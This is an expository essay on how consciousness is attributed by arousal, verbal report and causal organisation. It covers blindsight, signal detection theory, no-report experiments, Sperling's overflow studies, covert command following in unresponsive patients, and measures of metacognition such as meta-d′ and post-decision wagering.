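# Attributing consciousness by causal organisation, by report and by arousal

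## What is attributed and what the three approaches look at

To attribute consciousness to a being is to judge that it has experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain, and does not merely react. Hardly anyone disagrees about healthy adults who are awake. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) lists the cases where people do disagree, including infants and fetuses, patients who do not respond after brain injury, other animals, artificial intelligence, and neural organoids, which are cultures of brain cells grown from stem cells. In such cases, people have relied on three broad approaches, which look at arousal, report and causal organisation.

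The three approaches lead to different conclusions about whether an awake newborn is conscious. By arousal, meaning physiological wakefulness, it counts as conscious because its eyes are open and it passes between sleep and waking. By report it does not count, or at least nobody can show that it does, because it cannot speak, press a key on request or otherwise deliberately signal what it experiences. Researchers who rely on report often also rely on metacognitive access, the ability to represent or assess one's own mental states, since a person who says "I saw it" is describing a state of her own. Whether a newborn has that ability is doubtful. Neurons in a newborn's cortex already act back on the neurons that drive them, although Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe the connections among its cortical structures as restricted. Someone who judges by causal organisation and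 looks for such loops would lean towards calling the newborn conscious, but how firmly would depend on how much looping they require.

Causal organisation is the pattern of which parts of a system affect which. In the chain A → B → C, A acts on B and B acts on C. This system is feedforward, meaning that no path leads from any part back to itself. If C also acts on A, the chain becomes the ring A → B → C → A. The ring is recurrent because a change in A travels through B and C and helps determine what A does later. The shape of the pattern, especially whether it contains loops, is the system's causal topology.

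Watching the parts is not enough to find their causal organisation. Suppose each part lights up one second after the part before it. In the ring, a single pulse goes round, so A lights every three seconds. If an outside clock switches A on every three seconds in the chain, a recording of the lights would be identical. Telling the two apart requires interfering, for instance by holding C dark for one turn. In the ring, the pulse then stops and A never lights again, while in the chain A still lights on schedule.

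Theorists who look at causal organisation differ over which causal loops matter. Tononi and Koch defend integrated information theory, which concerns the causal power a system has over itself, and conclude from it that feedforward networks are not conscious, however complex. Others look at loops that run through the body and its surroundings, as when a newborn's cry brings milk and the milk ends the crying, or at whether a system keeps its own variables within bounds.

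### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The three verdicts on the newborn may not concern the same thing. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two concepts that people conflate under the word "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is having experience at all, which means there is something it is like to be the system. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with near-synonyms and examples, such as hearing a sound or being in pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the guidance of action. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's definition, by which a state is access-conscious if having it leaves a representation of its content "poised" for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. For example, someone who sees a cup has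 the information ready for use whether or not she ever mentions the cup.

The distinction matters because some arguments blur it, including one based on blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a region of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. If an experimenter shows a vertical line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, some of these patients reliably guess right. Yet they do not use the information in reasoning or in planning what to do. Several writers inferred that consciousness serves to make information usable in those ways. Block replies that both kinds of consciousness are missing in the blind field, so the case cannot show that experience is what makes information usable. That function plainly belongs to whatever underlies access, and these writers tacitly attribute it to experience.

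Anyone judging whether the newborn is conscious can make the same mistake. Bayne and colleagues want a test to detect phenomenal consciousness, but speech, key presses and well-aimed movements primarily show that information is available. Inferring experience from this requires a further premise.

Block compares the confusion to one in seventeenth-century Florence, where experimenters used one word for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. Both tests were sound. Two sides that disagree about whether a newborn is conscious may likewise each be correctly detecting something different, or one side may be mistaken about experience.

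### Capacity, state and content

Even if "conscious" refers only to having experience, "Is the newborn conscious?" combines three questions: whether a being can be conscious at all (capacity), whether it is conscious now (state) and what it is conscious of (content). Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, an adult under deep anaesthesia has the capacity for consciousness but, if the drug has worked, is not conscious now. A blindsight patient guessing about a line is conscious, though apparently not of the line.

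Arousal helps establish whether someone is in a conscious state only if we already accept that they have the capacity for consciousness. An anaesthetist who sees an adult's eyes open already knows that adults can be conscious, but someone observing a newborn can't assume the same of newborns. Tononi and Koch count activity in the brainstem and midbrain among the "enabling factors" of experience, along with a beating heart that supplies the brain with blood. These are necessary for any human experience, but not necessarily sufficient. Whether someone is awake or asleep is also an imperfect guide to whether they are conscious. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly called the vegetative state) have periods of wakefulness but show no behaviour that suggests awareness.

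Report works best for attributing content. In a binocular rivalry experiment, the experimenter shows a red grating to one of the subject's eyes and a green grating to the other. The gratings stay the same, but what she sees switches between red and green every few seconds, and the experimenter learns which she sees from her answer. Confidence ratings, which draw on metacognitive access, also indicate how sure she is. A truthful answer about content settles state and capacity too, since a person who sees red is conscious and therefore capable of consciousness, but the lack of an answer leaves content, state and capacity all undetermined.

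Causal organisation bears mainly on capacity, because wiring persists when a system's state changes. But the parts can influence one another less even while the anatomy stays the same, so theorists also use causal organisation to judge state. Tononi and Koch extend it to content, claiming to have a calculus for whether a physical system is conscious and what it is conscious of. That claim is much stronger than the observation that a newborn's cortex contains loops, which at most gives a reason to think that the newborn meets one condition for being conscious.

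### Criterion and measure

A criterion is a claim about what makes a system conscious. A measure is an observable sign from which people infer that a system is conscious, whatever makes it so. The same item can serve as either.

Most researchers treat report as a measure of consciousness. Tononi and Koch call it the laboratory's gold standard, but they also hold that a dreamer has experiences whether or not anyone wakes her to ask. Some theories treat access, on which report depends, as a criterion for consciousness. According to global workspace theory, consciousness occurs when information enters a "workspace" that makes it available across the brain's systems, so availability is part of what it is to be conscious.

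Command following can also be used in both ways. A doctor asks an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis, then checks whether the patient's brain activity resembles that of healthy people following the same instruction. A match is ordinarily evidence of consciousness. But Bayne and colleagues note that someone with a "deflationary" conception of consciousness could say that any system that reliably follows commands is conscious by definition. On that view, following the command is not a sign of something further.

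Causal organisation is a criterion for consciousness in integrated information theory, but it can also be the basis for a measure. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), initially inspired by the theory, measures how varied and widespread the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. A doctor who rejects the theory can still use the index if it distinguishes conscious from unconscious people well enough.

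What follows from a failure depends on which of the two has failed. If the ability to report were what made a being conscious, the newborn's silence would answer the question, and the answer would be no. If report is only a sign, the question stays open, because a conscious newborn and an unconscious one would be equally silent. The point has a simple form in probability. After a being fails a test, the odds that it is conscious equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

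P(fail | conscious) / P(fail | not conscious).

A newborn is certain to fail a test of speech whether or not it is conscious, so the result doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. An adult who hears the question, understands it and normally talks is much less likely to stay silent if conscious, so silence counts as evidence against consciousness.

Failing a criterion yields a "no" only if the theorist holds that the condition is necessary. If it is merely sufficient, the question stays open for a being that does not meet it. The "no" is also only as secure as the theory. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, use "criterion" more loosely, for practical standards of assessment. For signs such as goal-directed behaviour and episodic memory they mostly prefer "indicator", since "criterion" suggests a hard threshold,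 and they warn that an entity might be conscious without showing these signs.

### The calibration problem

Nobody can observe another being's experience, so nobody can directly check how good a measure of consciousness is by trying it on conscious and non-conscious beings and counting the mistakes. Bayne and colleagues point out that anyone who had an independent way of telling which beings are conscious would not need the measure.

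Researchers begin with people who can say what they experience. *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (Michel, 2023) describes a typical experiment. A shape appears briefly on a screen and a mask follows at once. The participant presses a button for "square" or "diamond", then another for "seen" or "guessed", and does this about two thousand times. Researchers first come to trust other measures because they agree with answers like these. But they also need to know whether the answers track experience. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel calls this the problem of coordination, which is the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what its users intend it to measure. Sceptics such as the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine think consciousness science cannot solve it because, if introspection is the only way to investigate experience, researchers have nothing to check it against and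 cannot tell a correct report from a biased one.

Thermometry began with a similar difficulty. Barwich and Chang (2015) observe in *Sensory Measurements* that nobody can measure temperature directly, so designing instruments to measure it is circular. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed only that one thing was hotter than another, and investigators checked them against what felt hot and cold. Once thermoscopes agreed with touch in ordinary cases, people could use them to correct touch in unusual ones. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows the same temperature throughout.

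Investigators of temperature also had to check thermometers against each other. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, gives readings for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Measures of consciousness may have a similar problem. Their agreement about a talking adult and an adult in dreamless sleep is weak evidence that they agree about cases in between. A newborn could be one of those cases, or might not fall on the scale at all.

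Michel takes encouragement from this history, because investigators improved on touch even though it was an imperfect standard. He thinks two rough principles can play a similar role for consciousness. The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, so scores on the square-or-diamond task have some credibility. People can also usually tell whether they are conscious of something, so their answers of "seen" or "guessed" have some credibility too. Agreement between scores and answers then supports both. In blindsight, where they conflict, he sides with the patient's answer. He claims only that calibration is possible and under way.

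Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, shares the conclusion but finds the argument too quick. The lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, so touch must be wrong somewhere, whatever an instrument shows. Blindsight patients consistently deny seeing anything, so their reports contain no such contradiction. People also seem to have learnt the principle linking good performance to consciousness by introspection, from their own case, and it is not obvious how a measure that rests on introspection could overrule it.

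His answer uses a different example, in which the same hand finds one bucket cold and another warm, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Touch and thermometers agree so often that the best explanation is a common cause. If nobody can find a fault in this thermometer reading, the best explanation of the mismatch is that the hand was wrong, although the buckets might still differ. Researchers could treat reports the same way. They could look for a mechanism that explains why reports, behaviour and brain activity usually go together, then use evidence of that mechanism to decide the cases in which they conflict. People already overrule reports in extreme cases. For example, nobody believes the reports of patients with Anton syndrome, who have severe visual deficits from damage to the occipital cortex but deny any deficit and describe scenes they have made up.

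The method works only if such a mechanism exists, and researchers start looking for it in people who can talk. An adult's report may be wrong, but it gives researchers something to explain. With newborns, researchers have behaviour and brain activity but no report, so any measure they use will contain any errors that came from the adult reports it was based on.

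## Verbal report as evidence

An adult's report can go wrong at any point between the experience and the key press, and the choice of keys matters. The simplest arrangement has two keys, like the "seen" and "guessed" buttons in the square-or-diamond experiment. A key press counts as a report because the experimenter has explained in words what each key means and the participant chooses one deliberately.

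People who can press only one of two keys, for "seen" or "not seen", cannot report a faint impression. Ramsøy and Overgaard's Perceptual Awareness Scale has four steps. *Seeing without Seeing* describes where the steps came from. Healthy people looked at triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and the researchers asked how they would grade the clarity of what they saw. Everyone wanted more than two grades, and they generally agreed on four: not seen, a weak glimpse of something they could not identify, an almost clear image and a clear image. In later experiments, the more clearly people said they saw a figure, the faster they named it and the more often they were right.

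However, *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reprints the scale's instructions and criticises them as ambiguous, because they define the third step partly by how vivid the stimulus is and partly by how certain the person feels about her answer. No step fits someone who is certain that a very faint line is vertical. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, the experimenters trained a blindsight patient to distinguish clarity from confidence. She then said that she had used the higher steps for visual experiences in her supposedly blind field. A two-key test might have recorded those experiences as guesses.

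*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* lists some studies in which awareness of a stimulus appears suddenly and others in which it passes through intermediate stages. A participant who reports her awareness with four keys may spread her answers over them in either case, so that spread doesn't settle whether experience itself comes in grades.

Reports also come after the experience they describe. In *Retrospective Attention Interacts with Stimulus Strength to Shape Working Memory Performance*, participants rated their awareness only after they had done another task and received feedback on it. The experimenters told them to rate what they had first seen, not what they remembered, but nobody could check whether they did.

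### Why people trust report

The argument for trusting report starts from the idea that only the subject has a direct "view from within", as *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* puts it, and that everyone else must rely on her testimony and behaviour. If she also judges her experience correctly and says what she judges, her "I see red" is excellent evidence that she sees red. To infer from "I see nothing" that she has no visual experience, we must also assume that she would have noticed and mentioned any she had.

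Nobody is better placed to report an experience than the person having it, but that person can still be wrong. How well people judge their own experience depends partly on what they attend to. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which people counted the passes in a basketball video, and half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walking through the scene. Their reports don't show whether they had no experience of the gorilla, or had one but did not recognise it or remember it long enough to mention it, because they would sincerely answer "no" in either case.

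The words also have to come from a judgement about experience. Tononi and Koch doubt that a person who walks and talks in her sleep is experiencing anything. Bayne and colleagues warn that following commands could be a reliable sign of consciousness in humans but not in some AI systems. So the strength of a report as evidence depends on who gives it, and it is greatest for awake adults, whose reports researchers have studied most.

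The weakest assumption in using verbal report as evidence is that someone who had an experience would report it. A newborn can't report anything, and neither can an adult who has lost the ability to move. Even an adult who can speak may see a stimulus and answer "unseen" only because she is cautious about saying "seen".

### Response bias

An honest participant still has to decide how strong an impression must be before she calls it "seen". *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* presents such answers as internal decisions about visibility, made along a single dimension from unaware to aware. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions under noise, provides separate measures of how well a person can tell a stimulus from a blank and how readily she says "seen".

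Suppose that each trial gives her some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random. On blank trials the amounts follow a bell curve centred at −0.5, and on trials with a shape they follow one centred at +0.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, so here d′ = 1. If she says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold c, then

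P("seen" | shape) = N(0.5 − c)

P("seen" | blank) = N(−0.5 − c)

where N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With the threshold at 0, she says "seen" on about 69% of trials with a shape and 31% of blank trials. If she raises the threshold to 1, the figures fall to about 31% and 7%. An experimenter can recover d′ by converting each pair of percentages back into positions on the bell curve and subtracting. The first pair gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and the second gives −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. More than half of her "seen" answers to shapes have gone, yet she tells shapes from blanks exactly as well as before.

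The calculation doesn't show which threshold matches her experience, because her sensitivity is 1 in both of the following cases. In the first, she begins to experience the shape when the evidence passes 0 but says "seen" only when it passes 1, so on about 38% of trials with a shape she sees it and denies seeing it. In the second, her experience begins at 1 but she says "seen" from 0 upwards, so on the same 38% of trials she claims to see a shape that she does not experience.

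People's expectations can shift their threshold for reporting that they saw something. In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) flashed faces, often too briefly to be seen. They told participants to expect to detect about half, because people who thought they were doing badly might start to report faces more readily, including faces that weren't there. They also excluded two people who had too many false alarms. Such precautions keep the threshold steadier, which helps when comparing conditions, but it may still be too high or too low.

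### Experiments without report

People who have to report seeing a face also hold it in memory, classify it and choose which key to press. Brain activity that accompanies reports of "seen" but not "unseen" could belong to any of these steps. Which step it belongs to matters to theories of consciousness. In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block groups these theories by where in the brain their supporters look. Global workspace theorists and higher-order theorists expect circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to take part in conscious perception. Higher-order theorists hold that a perception is conscious when it is accompanied by a cognitive state about it. Supporters of integrated information theory and of recurrent processing look mainly to sensory areas further back.

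Frässle and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Rivalry*, tried to track what people saw without asking them to report it. They showed each eye a grating, as in the red and green example, but one moved left and the other moved right. People's eyes slowly follow the direction they see and then jerk back, and the researchers confirmed that these movements matched what people reported. They then scanned people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Participants reported each switch in one condition and only watched in the other. The researchers compared both conditions with a replay in which the picture itself changed direction. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes a near-total loss of rivalry-related frontal activity when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity reflects reporting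 and introspection and does not drive the switches.

Duman and colleagues cite contrary evidence from electrode recordings by Kapoor and colleagues, in monkeys that watched rivalling images without reporting what they saw. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired according to which image the monkeys apparently saw. Electrodes detect neural activity that fMRI can miss, so the frontal areas in the human scans may have looked quiet partly because fMRI was not sensitive enough.

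The second well-known case concerns the P3b, a brain wave that electroencephalography (EEG) detects at the scalp about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. Many researchers took it for a signature of consciousness. In *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020) had observers report what they saw on half of the trials and give no report on the other half. The P3b was strong when observers reported and absent when they did not.

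The 2024 experiment with faces extended this result. A face appeared for 8 milliseconds, and a mask followed 17 to 83 milliseconds after the face's onset. The 25 participants in the final sample saw the face almost never at the two shortest intervals, about half the time at 50 milliseconds and almost always at the two longest. In other blocks they pressed a key only for an occasional green ring, which was as likely to appear without a face as with one. The P3b again vanished when people did not report the faces. An earlier wave, the N2, rose sharply from the intervals at which people missed the face to those at which they saw it, even when they were only looking for rings. Cohen and colleagues argue that the N2 occurs later than sensory theories predict but earlier than cognitive theories do.

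A stimulus that people do not have to report might also look fainter to them, but this probably doesn't explain the missing P3b. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, showed people striped patches at a contrast of 0.6 and then asked them to reproduce the contrast from memory. On average, people set it to 0.33 after watching without reporting and to 0.57 after reporting. But the P3b stayed much the same whether people perceived the patches as stronger or weaker. It is also unclear whether the unreported patches really looked fainter, since people may just have remembered them worse.

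Block objects that people keep thinking when they stop reporting, which he calls the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey that spends hours watching gratings drift up and down, with nothing else to do, may well think "up" or "down" as it sees each movement. Electrodes in its prefrontal cortex could then record those thoughts, even if that region contributed nothing to the seeing. Cohen and colleagues accept that their participants may likewise have silently named or remembered the faces.

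To get round this, Block turns to an experiment in which people have nothing particular to think about. Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, showed each eye a different field of moving dots, and every dot changed direction about three times a second. If the two fields had different colours, people noticed when their perception switched from one eye's field to the other's. If the colours matched, the constant changes of direction hid the switch, and people detected it no better than chance. A separate test varied the density of the dots. People generally reported the density of one eye's field and not a blend of the two, which suggests that perception was still alternating. When the colours matched, the scans showed no detectable prefrontal response to the switches.

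Block counts this as some evidence against a prefrontal basis for conscious perception, but he concedes that fMRI might miss fine differences and that electrode recordings could still reverse the result. Duman and colleagues cite a different reply from Phillips and Morales, that frontal areas may be involved in people's awareness of what they see even if those areas do not start the switches. Duman and colleagues also think that boredom weakens the whole method. People without a task drift into daydreams, so comparing them with people who report may show what the brain does when people disengage. That seems to be a problem for passive viewing, but less of one for the search for green rings, which kept people looking where the faces appeared.

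All of these experiments still rely on report to some extent. *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* checked the eye-movement method against the manual reports of 24 observers and found close but not perfect agreement, so any errors in those reports would carry over to the method. The N2 result also depends on report, because the researchers used people's "seen" answers to determine where to expect a jump.

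### The overflow dispute

Block describes the unnoticed switches as accessible but mostly not accessed. People could have reported any change in the dots, but they did not pick out the changes that came from rivalry. He has long argued more generally that people experience more than they can report, and the classic evidence for this comes from experiments with letters.

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five letters, although they insisted they had seen more. He then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose. They had not known which row he would choose, so they must still have had information about roughly nine of the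 twelve letters when the tone sounded. The advantage disappeared if the tone came a second later.

Block infers that people experience the particular shapes of nearly all the letters, while the short-term memory from which they report holds only about four. Experience would then "overflow" access. Each letter is available if the tone picks its row, but people cannot report all of them, which is enough for Block's argument.

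His critics accept the figure of nine letters but deny that people experienced them all. The letters might be stored unconsciously until the tone brings one row into consciousness. Or people might see that there are letters everywhere without seeing which letters they are. In *Perceptual Illusions in Brief Visual Presentations*, de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) put letter-like shapes into the rows that people did not have to report. People still felt that they had seen only letters, which suggests that they filled in detail they had not seen. A defender of overflow can answer that people saw the odd shapes for an instant and forgot them before anyone asked.

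Block and his critics disagree mainly about whether to believe people when they say that they saw every letter. This too is a report, and Block needs it to be right about the richness of the experience even though people cannot supply the details. His critics have to explain the report without accepting that the experience was so rich, and they rely on other reports to do so. Sperling's results show only that a person's failure to name a letter is poor evidence that she had no usable information about it.

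### Answering through brain activity

The problem is more severe for people who cannot move at all. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient who met the criteria for the vegetative state. When asked to imagine playing tennis or moving around her home, she showed brain responses indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers. The researchers concluded that she was aware.

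The Psychologist quoted the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who urged caution because the patient had few brain lesions, while most vegetative patients have massive ones. Her motor pathways were intact, so he also asked why she did not move deliberately if she was conscious. Neurologists now call this gap between brain responses and behaviour cognitive motor dissociation.

Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, found responses of this kind in 5 of 54 patients. One of the five also answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and the other for "no". These answers are hard to explain as an automatic reaction to the word "tennis".

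Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data on 353 adults from six centres. Examiners tested each patient's behaviour at the bedside, and researchers then looked for responses to commands with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The 241 included patients in a minimally conscious state, who already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

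| Result at the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Followed commands or spoke intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The much-quoted one in four does not mean that a quarter of apparently unconscious patients are conscious. *Can she hear me?*, a later discussion of experience and suffering in such patients, gives "up to 1 in 4" for people with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, but the nearest group in the original sample had a rate of one in five. Even that figure may not apply to other hospitals, because the sample was one of convenience and the rate of cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. Patients tested with both fMRI and EEG responded far more often (36 of 79) than those who had only one test (24 of 162), perhaps partly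 because they had two chances to pass. Agreement between the two tests was close to chance.

Bodien and colleagues nevertheless treat a pass as trustworthy, because a patient has to understand the instruction and keep up the task for minutes. The best-known candidates for unconscious command following are patients who follow commands during epileptic absence seizures. They are a weak counterexample because, as Bayne and colleagues note, they seem to manage only well-practised movements and may not be fully unconscious.

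A failure on the imagery task is much weaker evidence than a success. Of the 112 patients who had followed commands or spoken at the bedside, 69 (about 62%) failed on fMRI and EEG. If unresponsive patients who are conscious fail equally often, and unconscious patients always fail, a failure multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.62. A doctor who put the probability of consciousness at 50% before the test should lower it only to about 38%. The drop may be even smaller, because conscious patients who can't respond at the bedside may find the imagery task harder than those who can.

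A patient who passes the scanner test has made a report by the same standard as someone who presses a key. She has understood a request and deliberately produced the signal that the researchers asked for, which they recognise because healthy people produced it first. The method therefore works for people who have lost control of their muscles but still have enough language, memory and attention to cooperate. Block asks whether some vegetative patients might be conscious but lack the cognition even to imagine playing tennis. Such patients would fail the test however well the scanner worked.

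## Metacognitive access

To report an experience, a person needs some grasp of her own mental states, called metacognitive access. Researchers use this access in two ways. Higher-order theorists treat it as a criterion of consciousness, holding that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it. Many experimenters use it only as a measure, assuming that people whose confidence tracks their accuracy are probably aware of what they are judging. This assumption could be right even if the criterion is wrong, because someone may consciously see a shape and usually know how well she sees it without that knowledge making the seeing conscious.

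### Higher-order theories

*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) defines first-order representations as those about the observer's environment, and higher-order representations as those about first-order ones. When someone looks at a cup through fog, her first-order representation is about the cup. A higher-order representation might be that she is seeing a cup, or seeing it badly.

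The philosopher David Rosenthal gave the best-known argument that consciousness requires higher-order representation. In outline it runs:

1. A mental state is conscious only if one is aware of being in it.
2. To be aware of being in a state, one must represent oneself as being in it.
3. So a mental state is conscious only if one represents oneself as being in it.

*A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* quotes Rosenthal's wording of the first premise, that "conscious mental states are states we are in some way aware of". The premise is plausible because a pain that someone was in no way aware of would hardly seem conscious.

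Block has suggested a way to resist the second premise. Just as we smile our smiles simply by smiling, we may be aware of our experiences simply by having them, with no further representation. *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* replies that people have unconscious states too, so Block must explain why having one state brings awareness and having another does not. That demand is fair, but a theorist who thinks that conscious perception depends on loops in sensory cortex can answer that only the conscious state involves those loops.

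The argument also seems to lead to a regress. If the higher-order representation had to be conscious, it would need a third representation about it, and so on. Rosenthal avoids this by allowing the higher-order state to be unconscious. But then people will usually not notice their higher-order states, which makes it hard to check that every conscious state has one. Introspection can't show this either, because to introspect a state is already to represent it. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* (Marchesi, 2021) defends the theory against several objections, including one about this lack of evidence. Higher-order theorists seem unwilling to concede that the theory comes from analysing the concept of consciousness, but Marchesi argues that some of the objections have satisfactory answers even if it does. In that case, brain scans are unlikely to confirm the first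 premise.

### Global workspace theory

For information to be conscious, global workspace theory requires only that it enter the workspace. Many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and most of their results never enter it. Memory, language and planning can all use the results that do. If a phone rings while someone is reading, she can stop reading, mention the phone or decide to ignore it, because each of these systems has the information that it is ringing. None of this requires her to represent that she is hearing something, or to judge how well she hears it. Higher-order theories do require a step of this kind, which *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* sums up as knowing that one knows.

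A system might also assess itself without making the result widely available. A hearing aid, for example, could estimate the noise in its own signal and use the estimate only to adjust a filter. The workspace notion of access is narrower than Block's. In Sperling's experiment, a tone picked out some of the letters to report. It could have picked out the others instead, so they too were poised for use, which is enough for access on Block's view. A workspace theorist counts them as accessed only if they entered the workspace.

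### Measuring metacognition

Experimenters usually study metacognition through confidence ratings. Suppose a participant judges whether a striped patch tilts left or right, then says whether her confidence is high or low. Her first-order sensitivity, d′, measures how well her answers distinguish the two tilts. Her metacognitive sensitivity measures how well her confidence distinguishes her right answers from wrong ones.

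*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains why the correlation between confidence and accuracy is a misleading measure of metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. A shy participant may rate her confidence as "low" on every answer even though she can tell which ones were shaky. Task difficulty also affects the correlation. If she answers at chance, her right answers are lucky guesses, based on evidence no better than that behind her wrong ones.

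Maniscalco and Lau describe their measure, meta-d′, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. It starts from an imaginary ideal self-rater, whose confidence is based on all and only the evidence behind the answers. Given this rater's d′ and how often it would be confident when wrong, a researcher can use signal detection theory to calculate how often it would be confident when right. A participant's meta-d′ is the d′ at which the ideal rater's confidence would separate right from wrong answers just as well as the participant's confidence does.

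Take a participant with d′ = 1.5 and no preference for either answer. She is right on N(0.75), or about 77%, of trials. An ideal self-rater with the same d′ who was highly confident on 65% of right answers would be highly confident on only 30% of wrong ones. The participant is also highly confident on 65% of her right answers, but on 48% of her wrong ones. An ideal rater would separate them this poorly only if d′ were 0.75, so her meta-d′ is 0.75 and

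meta-d′ / d′ = 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

Her confidence ratings reflect only half of the sensory evidence that was available for her answers. The ratio doesn't show why. Fleming and Lau point out that extra noise in the evidence behind her ratings would lower it, as would a standard for "high" confidence that drifted from trial to trial.

The ratio also does not show that she half experienced the patches. She might have seen every patch vividly but judged her own accuracy badly, or she might have seen nothing and picked up a weak hint from how easily each answer came to her. Nor does the ratio measure her overall level of confidence, so someone who calls nearly everything a guess can still score 1 if her few confident answers tend to be correct.

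The ratio also has practical faults. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that it still depends somewhat on how well people do the task, and that the same person's score varies a good deal between tests with the usual number of trials. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared the ratio with the alternatives and found none that clearly outperformed it.

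Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to what someone sees. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference and rate their confidence. On other trials, people adjusted a second line to match the one they had seen, which separately measured how long it looked. One group saw lines with arrowheads that made them look longer or shorter. A second group lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other, and a third saw one length more often. Across two experiments with 204 people, the penalties and frequencies shifted confidence as well as answers, so confidence does not uniquely reflect how things look, even when people answer honestly.

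### Blindsight and wagering

Patients with blindsight guess correctly about things they deny seeing. Both higher-order and workspace theories can explain this, so blindsight doesn't favour one over the other. Hakwan Lau, a higher-order theorist and co-author of the work on meta-d′, holds that these patients have the first-order representation without the corresponding higher-order one (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*). A workspace theorist can say instead that the information never becomes widely available.

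Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to measure the patients' lack of awareness without asking about it. Participants made a judgement and then bet a small or large sum on being right. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the advantage of using money is that it discourages people from withholding knowledge they have little confidence in.

The researchers' best-known participant was GY, who has blindsight after a car accident. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that he correctly judged whether a faint grating was present on 70% of trials, but bet high on only 48% of his correct choices. With stakes of 1 and 2, always betting high would have earned him an average of 0.8 per trial, compared with 0.4 for always betting low. When he was aware of the stimulus, he bet high. The researchers concluded that in his blind field he did not know when he was right.

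The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out how often he bet high when he was wrong. In the same team's experiment on letter strings, people learned some strings that followed a hidden rule, then judged whether new strings followed it. They were right 81% of the time and bet high after only 45% of correct choices, which alone would suggest they didn't know when they were right. But they bet high after 32% of wrong choices, so their bets did carry some information about their accuracy.

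People may also bet low because they dislike losing. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had 13 people judge whether a briefly flashed string was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. As the larger sum rose, people bet it less often after correct answers, although their d′ for the words stayed the same. For the hardest strings, their bets also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with sensitivity falling from 0.91 at £1 to 0.50 at £10. An experimenter who relied on bets could conclude that people had become less aware of the words when only the stakes had changed.

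In Fleming and Dolan's model, a loss weighed on average 2.74 times as much as an equal gain. Leaving aside other features of the model, a bet with a 70% chance of winning is then worth

0.7 − (0.3 × 2.74) ≈ −0.12

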